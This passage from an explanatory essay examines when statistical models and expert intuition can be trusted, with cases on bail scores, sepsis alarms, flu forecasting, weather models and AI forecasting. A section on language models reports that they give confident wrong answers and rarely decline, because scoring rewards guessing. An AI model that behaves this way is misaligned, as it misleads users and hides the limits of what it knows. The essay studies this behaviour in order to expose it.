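A second example is a rule for predicting which defendants will fail to appear in court. Researchers had 64 pieces of information on each defendant in 165,000 cases, and reduced them to a rule that uses only age and earlier failures to appear. A defendant gets 3 points for being 18 to 20 years old, 2 for being 21 to 30 and 1 for being 31 to 50. One earlier failure to appear adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. The rule recommends bail above 3.5 points, so it would release a 25-year-old with no earlier failures (2 points) without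 bail, but recommend bail for a 25-year-old with one (4 points). Gigerenzer reports that this rule matched complex models that used all 64 pieces of information, and did better than the judges. In Dane County, by contrast, the bail score made more errors than the judge on the same criterion, so a rule that works in one court still needs to be tested before another court relies on it.

### Is the problem structured?

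*Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* sorts decision problems into three kinds. A structured problem is well defined and has a single best solution, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. A semi-structured problem has several workable solutions with different advantages, such as two treatments with different side effects. An unstructured problem, such as whether a dying patient should continue treatment, has no solution that everyone would accept, because the answer depends on what the person wants. A model can estimate the patient's chance of living another year, but it cannot work out from past cases how much this patient would value another year in hospital.

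Outcomes may be hard to predict even when the problem is well structured. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave research teams data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and 160 teams submitted predictions. The cues were fixed, the outcomes were on record, and every team faced the same test. Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes, which was slightly better than a benchmark model with four variables.

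The teams could build their models on only half of the families, which left about six variables for every family. Dawes's rule of thumb is to have 15 or 20 cases for every variable. This shortage of cases helps explain why complex models predicted little better than the benchmark. The survey may also have missed what mattered, or the decisive events may have happened after the child turned nine, so these results do not show that the lives themselves were unpredictable. Still, a social worker who used the best of these models to pick out individual families would often have been wrong.

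### Is the conclusion clear enough to check and act on?

A model's predictions must be specific enough to check against what happens. If it gives many patients a 20% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days, we can check whether about 20% of them do. A prediction that a patient "may be at increased risk" is too vague to be wrong, so it can't help us judge how far to trust the model. It must also be possible to record the outcome reliably, so that two people recording the same case would record the same outcome. Loan defaults easily meet this standard, but judgements of whether someone became a good army officer do not, because they depend on who is asked.

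A model that improves accuracy only slightly may cost more than it saves. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year, each mistake costs $400, and a model costs $100,000 a year to build, run and check. To break even, the model has to prevent 250 mistakes a year, which means raising accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. A lender with the same costs but only 1,000 decisions a year would need an improvement of 25 points.

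Kahneman and Klein consider personal loans a clear success for algorithms. Defaults are hard to spot because they are rare, but lenders have many cases with recorded outcomes. They say algorithms make loan decisions fairer, faster and less costly, but give no figures. They add that people must keep monitoring the algorithm, because conditions may change after a lender introduces it.

### Very low and very high validity

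According to Kahneman and Klein, algorithms clearly outperform people in two opposite settings. In the first, validity is low but not zero. People have trouble noticing weak cues among chance events and applying them consistently. Statistical analysis can find a weak relation in a large set of cases, and a formula then applies it the same way every time.

This argument depends on judges getting worse when the cues are weak, as Kahneman and Klein think they do. Suppose a judge's weights match the correct ones at 0.9, the judge's consistency is 0.8 and the judge notices nothing beyond the weighted sum. By the lens model equation, this judge reaches 72% of the best formula's accuracy whether that accuracy is 0.9 or 0.3, so low validity alone does not increase the formula's relative advantage. If weak cues also lower the match to 0.7 and consistency to 0.6, the judge reaches only 42% of the formula's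 accuracy, or 0.13 when the formula's is 0.30. The formula is then more than twice as accurate as the judge, but it still leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained.

In the second setting, validity is so high that almost perfect performance is possible. People know what to do, but their attention sometimes lapses. Kahneman and Klein's example is automatic trains at airports. If a driver made one mistake in 10,000 stops and an automatic system one in a million, the driver would make 100 times as many mistakes.

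Between these extremes, people have a better chance of matching a model, because they usually find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein observe that the studies in Meehl's tradition contain no case of clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used. Libby's loan officers are a near exception from outside the clinic, since a single financial ratio classified more firms correctly than they did.

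### When human intuition becomes skilled

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. Fire commanders usually consider only one plan. They recognise a type of fire, imagine how the usual response would go, and change the plan if they foresee a problem. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers who went through past incidents with them found a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature.

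Intuitive skill requires an environment with valid cues and enough practice to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. For example, an early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. When these conditions are missing, confidence in an intuition is not a good reason to trust it, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one.

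The requirements for skilled intuition partly match those for a reliable model:

| | Reliable model | Skilled intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Cues predict the outcome, even weakly, and go on doing so | Cues predict the outcome well enough for a person to notice |
| Cues | Someone has to list and record them | The expert may be unable to name them |
| Past cases | A body of similar recorded cases | Long practice |
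| Outcomes | A reliable, measurable criterion | Quick and clear feedback |
| Cost | Building and maintaining the model | Years of training |

A formula and a human judge both need regular patterns and a chance to learn from outcomes. Their main difference is that a formula can use recorded cues too weak for anyone to notice at work, while a person such as a nurse can use unrecorded cues that are strong enough to learn from experience.

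These requirements explain much of the difference in expertise between professions. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule in most professions.

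Routine weather forecasting meets both sets of requirements. A forecaster who states the chance of rain on 220 working days a year learns each outcome within a day and has seen 2,200 outcomes after ten years. But forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, which is rarer, so they get less practice at predicting it.

Models benefit from the same record. In 2024 Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GenCast, a machine-learning model trained on four decades of global weather. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based system on 97% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that system, put its own machine-learning model into daily operation in February 2025. Tests like GenCast's compare models with one another. Human forecasters normally see the models' output before they issue a forecast, so a test of their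 skill has to measure how much their changes improve on that output.

### Language models and one-off events

Whether a particular government will fall by December is a question about a single event, and no table lists hundreds of similar cases. Language models now come close to the best human forecasters on several tests, even though Kahneman and Klein's conditions seem to rule out using a model for such questions.

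Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecaster who always answers 50%. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still put the humans ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

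The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though this does not prove that the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In Metaculus's open competition that summer, AI systems took first, second and fifth place (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

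Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

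The second objection is that some of the AI systems' apparent judgement may be copied from market prices. About half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters see the current market price for these. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard scored worse than the market price, and that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. A high score on these questions therefore does not show that a system could have produced the forecasts without the market. The Metaculus results are better evidence of independent skill, because the bots there compete directly with professionals on new questions.

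These results weaken the condition that building a model requires many similar cases, since nobody trained these systems on a table of falling governments. But the systems still use past cases, which they find separately for each question. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that an AI system can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates, where a person short of time would have to rely on judgement. In a survey of 39 bot makers reported in *AI forecasting in 2026*, 34% of the prize winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already been settled, and none of the other respondents did. The survey is small, and the winners also differed in other ways, such as making more calls to the language model for each question.

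The results also count against a strict reading of the stable-world principle. World politics is a large world in Gigerenzer's sense, and language models are among the most complex algorithms. Still, the successful bots search for recent news and compute base rates, so part of their method resembles the simple rules he recommends. Without fresh information, they are as vulnerable to change as other models. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which language models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Access to newer documents made up only part of the loss.

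Checking a model still requires similar cases. The reason to trust a bot's forecast about one government is its record on hundreds of other questions, and that record covers only questions like those in the test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers most need answers to those questions, and no one has yet measured how well newer systems answer them.

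Forecasts of distant events are hard to check partly because they take so long to settle. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions settled so far are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Kahneman and Klein were pessimistic about long-term political forecasts, and good results over weeks or months do not refute that view. Nobody can score a ten-year forecast made in 2026 until 2036, and by then its users will probably have replaced the model that made it.

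## How models fail when those conditions do not hold

A common cause of failure is distribution shift, which occurs when people use a model on cases that differ from those they built it from. A model can also fail because its builders chose the wrong outcome to predict, or because nobody could see whether its predictions came true. A hospital's risk score looks the same on the screen whether or not the model is failing, so someone has to check for each kind of failure.

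### A different mix of cases

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and many hospitals use software to warn of it early. Suppose one such alarm goes off for 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of patients without it (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the alarm goes off for 80 of them and for 90 of the other 900, so 47% of its alarms are right. In a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same alarm goes off for 16 of them and for 98 of the other 980, so only 14% of its alarms are right, and nurses answer about six false alarms for every real one.

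In general, if a share π of patients have the illness,

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

This calculation keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed, but a new mix of patients often changes them too. The Epic Sepsis Model, which runs in hundreds of American hospitals, is the best-documented example. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very sick.

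Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version in four health systems. For each system, they found the score at which the alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alarm threshold (score from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
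| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alarms were right more often because a far smaller share of its patients without sepsis set them off. If Oregon's alarms had matched MetroHealth's specificity, about half of them would have been right. The hospitals' thresholds also differed. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

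Easy cases can also make a model look better than it is on the hard ones. The usual score for such models is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the illness gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group. But in 68% of these encounters the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

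Hospitals can check for this failure by running the model on their own recent patients before anyone acts on its alarms, and by counting true and false alarms separately for each important group of patients.

### A changed relation between cues and outcome

Sometimes the cases look the same as before, but the cues no longer predict the outcome as they did. Google Flu Trends, which did worse than repeating the latest week's figure, failed in this way twice. In spring 2009 a new flu strain arrived outside the normal season, and Google's estimates were too low, probably because some of the searches it relied on had followed winter rather than flu. Google then rebuilt the system. David Lazer and three colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the new version had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, at one point giving more than double the official share of doctor visits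 for flu-like illness.

Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's repeated changes to its search engine had weakened the link between flu searches and illness. For example, Google suggested further searches, so someone who looked up a cough might go on to look up flu. News reports about a bad flu season may also have led healthy people to search for it. In either case, searches could rise without more people being ill, and no one could have detected this from the search data alone.

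Comparing Google Flu Trends with the official figures each week would have exposed its overestimates early, because the figures arrived about two weeks late and the overestimates went on for months. Lazer and colleagues found that a forecast from the delayed official figures alone was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, and that combining the two was more accurate than using either one. The searches contained useful information, but the system needed regular correction. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

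Models can also get worse over time without such an obvious cause. In a 2022 study, Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. They used a stretch of past data to train each model, then tested it at many later dates. Performance declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. Different models trained on the same data also declined in different ways, so knowing that the data are changing slowly is not enough to predict how long a particular model will last.

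Developers often test a model on cases set aside at random from the same years as the training data, which can't show whether the model becomes less accurate over time. It is better to train on earlier years, test on later ones, and keep scoring the model after launch. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports that an analysis by the health news site STAT found that the predictive value of Epic's sepsis algorithm dropped significantly over time. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in the second version, but they followed it for less than six months.

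### A criterion that stands in for something else

A model can predict its criterion very well and still mislead people who care about something else. The standard example is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as regular contact with a nurse. The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but its developers had no direct record of need, so they trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

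In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined the program's scores for about 50,000 patients of one hospital. The program predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they got lower scores. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Ranking patients by illness instead of by predicted cost would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from about 18% to 47%.

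Obermeyer and colleagues found this error by comparing the number of active chronic illnesses, a second measure of need, among patients with equal scores. Tests of accuracy or calibration against cost would have missed the error, and more data would not have corrected it, because the model already predicted cost accurately. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a criterion that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

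A second measure is often available, but it may also be flawed. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower costs, so a count of diagnoses probably understates the needs of people with poor access to care.

### Outcomes that nobody sees, and predictions that change them

The selective labels problem, in which decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, affects sepsis models as well as bail scores. Studies that use hospital records usually count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor suspected an infection, which they infer from orders for antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes). Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this definition leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. For these patients, the analysis counts a correct warning as a false alarm and a missed case as a success.

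Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe in the data. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. In a 2015 paper, Rich Caruana and colleagues explain that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The prediction was accurate as long as doctors kept doing this, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

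The researchers noticed the mistake because that model was a list of readable rules. Their most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read, and they decided against using it on patients because it might contain similar errors. Asking people who know how patients get their treatment to read a model's rules is therefore a useful check, though it isn't possible with every model.

A prediction can also bring about its own outcome. Suppose a score marks 100 patients as almost certain to die after a cardiac arrest. With full treatment, 60 would die, but their doctors believe the score and stop treatment, and all 100 die. In the records, the score looks right every time. An effective warning has the opposite effect, because it prevents the outcome it predicts. If an alarm leads a nurse to treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis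 and the alarm counts as false.

Good accuracy after a launch is therefore weak evidence that a model helps. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed mathematically in 2025 that a model can lead doctors to worse treatment decisions and still accurately separate high-risk from low-risk patients after its introduction. They also showed that a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes. If treatment had improved, the model's predicted risks of death would now be too high.

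One way round this is to run the model for a while without showing clinicians its scores, and measure how well it predicts when it can't influence anything. This doesn't show whether the model does any good. To test that, researchers can show the prediction in a random half of cases, as in the Dane County bail trial, and compare what happens to the people in each half.

Researchers can use differences between decision-makers to study outcomes that past decisions have hidden. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have held, and those people's records show how a score performs on them. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this comparison in a 2018 paper on bail decisions in New York. This method can't show how a score performs on defendants whom even the most lenient judges hold.

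### Cases beyond past experience

Many models predict by combining the outcomes of similar past cases. A model that only averages past outcomes cannot predict a value above the highest in its data, and more flexible models are also unreliable outside the range of their data. Researchers can test this cleanly in weather forecasting by training a model on the historical record with the extremes removed, then checking how well it predicts them.

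In a 2025 paper, Yongqiang Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model, on historical data without any hurricanes or typhoons of category 3 or above, then tested it on category 5 storms. It forecast the storms but consistently underestimated their strength, at around category 2. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The problem is therefore with events stronger than any in the training data, and events that are new only to their region may cause no trouble.

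Machine-learning models show the same weakness on real record-breaking weather. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several leading models with the European weather centre's physics-based system, using only heat, cold and wind that broke previous records. The physics-based system was more accurate. The machine-learning models underestimated record heat and wind, and the error grew with the margin by which the event broke the record. A physics-based model also contains approximations fitted to past weather, but its basic equations hold in a heatwave of any strength.

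This is consistent with GenCast's better results on 97% of measures, because record-breaking days are too rare to affect an average much. Suppose one model is wrong by 1 degree on 999 days and by 10 degrees on the thousandth, and another is wrong by 1.1 degrees every day. The first has the lower average error (1.009 degrees against 1.1), but the second is far more accurate on the day when people most need a warning. Testers can check for this by scoring extreme cases separately and, as Sun and colleagues did, by leaving the most extreme cases out of the training data.

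### The Epic Sepsis Model, 2018 to 2026

Epic Systems, whose electronic record software serves more than half of American patients, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model used a weighted sum of cues to give every patient a new score every 15 minutes. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

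In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alarm threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model triggered alarms in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, it identified 183 (7%) whom doctors had not treated in time.

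In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap in accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis and dated its onset. Epic took its definition from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it, and antibiotics were among its cues. In Singh's view, Epic had measured something of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse it of miscalculating.

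Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms. That is true, but with a higher threshold the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at the low one. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

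A second Michigan study directly tested whether the model's accuracy depended on what doctors already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a blood culture was ordered. The model looked accurate mainly because it could use data from tests and treatments that doctors had ordered when they suspected sepsis. Anyone who had the times of the scores and orders could have run this check before the model went into use.

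A weak predictor may still be of some use. MetroHealth, the Cleveland hospital system, reported that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, when their clinicians could see Epic's warnings. The warnings may have worked partly by reminding staff to act on suspicions they already had. MetroHealth was reporting on its own study, however, and results elsewhere were less encouraging. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to workload and alarm fatigue as to the model.

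Epic released a second version in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying it began work on that version in February 2021, a few months before the critical study appeared. The new version adds up the results of many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with an international definition, Sepsis-3, which combines a suspected infection with signs of organ failure.

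These changes helped. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the second version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version, run silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis), the second version still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. The typical correct warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order.

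Clinicians could see the new scores during this study, so the alarms may have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues compared the rate of recorded sepsis before and after the version change and found no significant difference. Two silent tests, in which clinicians could not see the scores, support their result. Dutta and colleagues measured 0.89 in Massachusetts with a locally trained version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured 0.86 in three other hospitals around Boston with an untuned version. Prompting by the alarms is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

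All of these figures use one result per patient for the whole stay, usually based on the highest score. A clinician instead sees a stream of alarms, each right or wrong when it appears. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alarms for each true one. Part of the difference comes from a bias in the usual per-stay method. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the last hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Most patients without sepsis have short stays, which leave little time for a false alarm.

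The 0.62 figure may be unusually low. Using tuned versions, Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 on individual predictions over the same eight hours, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve. But even in those four health systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis in the next twelve hours.

Hospitals often respond by muting a patient's alarms after the first one, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the mute then blocks the later, correct one. So a hospital needs to test the whole alarm system, including the muting, and not only the score.

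The second version can also miss early cases, because it gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases there catches only 42% of the total.

The choice of criterion also affects the results. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis, which gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases among the same patients. The AUCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. When they used Sepsis-3 but counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, which suggests that in these hospitals some of the model's accuracy still comes from doctors' suspicions.

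TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic objected that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That objection seems fair for the new version, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one, compared with 95 using the new one. None of the 2026 studies was designed to test whether the new version saves lives.

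Epic's separate model for children has done badly in an outside test. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model detected 36% of 189 sepsis cases and only 3% of its alarms were correct. The article adds that a child who triggers no alarm has a 99% chance of not having sepsis. But only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so an alarm that never went off would have done just as well on that measure.

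### What is different about language models

A sepsis score uses a fixed list of cues, so a hospital can check whether a new patient's values lie within the range of past ones, but a language model accepts any text, and any part of it can affect the answer. Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT showed this in 2025 by altering patients' messages with changes that should make no medical difference, such as typing errors, extra spaces or hesitant phrases. The four models they tested became 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. Testing a model on neatly written cases is therefore a poor way to predict how it will handle messages from worried patients.

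Wrong answers from a language model are also hard to recognise, because they come in the same fluent prose as right ones, often with reasons attached. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, which is better than the zero for "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and "I don't know" would score better.

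OpenAI published figures for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined the remaining 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. More knowledgeable models can also give wrong answers instead of declining. In a test that the company Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at about 53%, but it gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it did not answer correctly, rather than declining them.

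In a 2025 study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues asked 12 models almost 2,000 clinical questions and had them state how confident they were in their answers. The models were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Even GPT-4o, which showed the largest difference, was on average only about five percentage points more confident in its right answers. That difference is too small for a doctor to use the model's stated confidence to decide which answers need a second look.

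*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions first released in January 2025, gave even worse results. The models of the time got fewer than one in ten questions right, and their stated confidence was typically off by more than 70 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the organisers had kept only questions that leading models answered wrongly, and any forecaster would look overconfident on a selection of their own mistakes. The results still show that the models' confidence did not fall when the questions became too hard for them.

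Results from forecasting are better. The systems that the Forecasting Research Institute found level with superforecasters in July 2026 had to state probabilities, and the Brier score penalises false confidence heavily, so their probabilities can't have been badly wrong on the whole. Seeing market prices for about half of the questions will have helped them. A system that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another, because it has different grounds for confidence when it forecasts next month's events than when it assesses a patient's symptoms.

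Users can measure a model's calibration as they would a weather forecaster's. A clinic could record the model's answers and stated confidence for several hundred of the clinic's own questions, have specialists settle the right answers without seeing the model's, and count how many of the "90% sure" answers were right. It could also word each question in several ways, since an answer that changes with the wording deserves little trust, whatever the stated confidence. The clinic would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the model, because one version's error record may not apply to the next.

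## What experienced people add, and when overruling a model pays

Tests on past cases show how often an aid is wrong, but the person using it has to decide whether it is wrong about the case at hand. People with long experience often override an aid because they think it is, and they have a serious argument for doing so.

### What experienced people notice

Klein's recognition-primed decision model of how experts decide comes from his work on fire commanders in the 1980s. The commanders usually considered only one plan, and moved on to a second only if they could not easily repair the first. Kahneman and Klein recall that Klein's team had expected the commanders to save time by comparing only two options. The commanders' method works only if the first idea is usually good, so it depends on a large store of remembered situations. By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000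 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. Researchers have since found the same way of deciding in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations.

On this view, a judgement can be sound even if the expert can't give reasons for it. Some of the cues that neonatal nurses used to recognise infection were the opposite of the signs in adults, so general knowledge of infection could have misled a newcomer. No formula could have used these cues until someone wrote them down. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and then built a training programme around the cues.

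Kahneman and Klein also consider recognising an abnormal case a mark of real expertise. Some doctors notice when a patient's features fit no familiar disease, and deliberately search for the diagnosis instead of settling for the nearest match. This ability matters when working with a model, because most models produce a score for odd cases as well as typical ones. Kahneman and Klein distinguish this ability from confidence. An expert who notices an anomaly has detected a mismatch in the outside world, whereas people are poor at telling which of their own intuitions are right.

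The evidence for these abilities is weaker than the evidence for formulas. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and compare them with less experienced practitioners. An expert can do well in that comparison and still predict worse than a formula. The nurses were quicker than a blood test, but that doesn't show whether they would beat a formula built on the same cues, or how often they suspected an infection in a healthy infant.

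### The broken leg

The best-known argument for overruling a formula comes from Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he broke his leg this morning. We should abandon the forecast. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact about a case that the model does not take into account. Formulas miss such facts because each one appears too rarely in past data to estimate a weight for it, and no list could include them all.

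People can easily override a model too often, because almost every case has some unusual feature. A broken leg is a better reason to override than most, because anyone can check it and nobody needs a psychological theory to see that it will keep the professor at home. A prisoner's remorse is a weaker reason for a parole board member to make an exception, because remorse is hard to observe and its effect on reoffending is uncertain. It is also common enough for researchers to test whether it predicts reoffending, as they would any other cue. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

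People can feel sure that a case is an exception and still be wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training with field tests and an interview. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict his performance. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but Kahneman felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. It arises partly because people are more confident when pieces of information fit together well, even if the pieces only repeat one another.

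### How often an override has to be right

Suppose an aid makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. A person overrides it in 100 of them, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. An override reverses the answer, so it corrects the aid's errors and spoils its right answers. If the aid was wrong in 60 of the 100 cases, the total rises to 800 + 60 − 40 = 820. If it was wrong in 35, the total falls to 800 + 35 − 65 = 770. In general, if the person overrides n cases and the aid was wrong in w of them,

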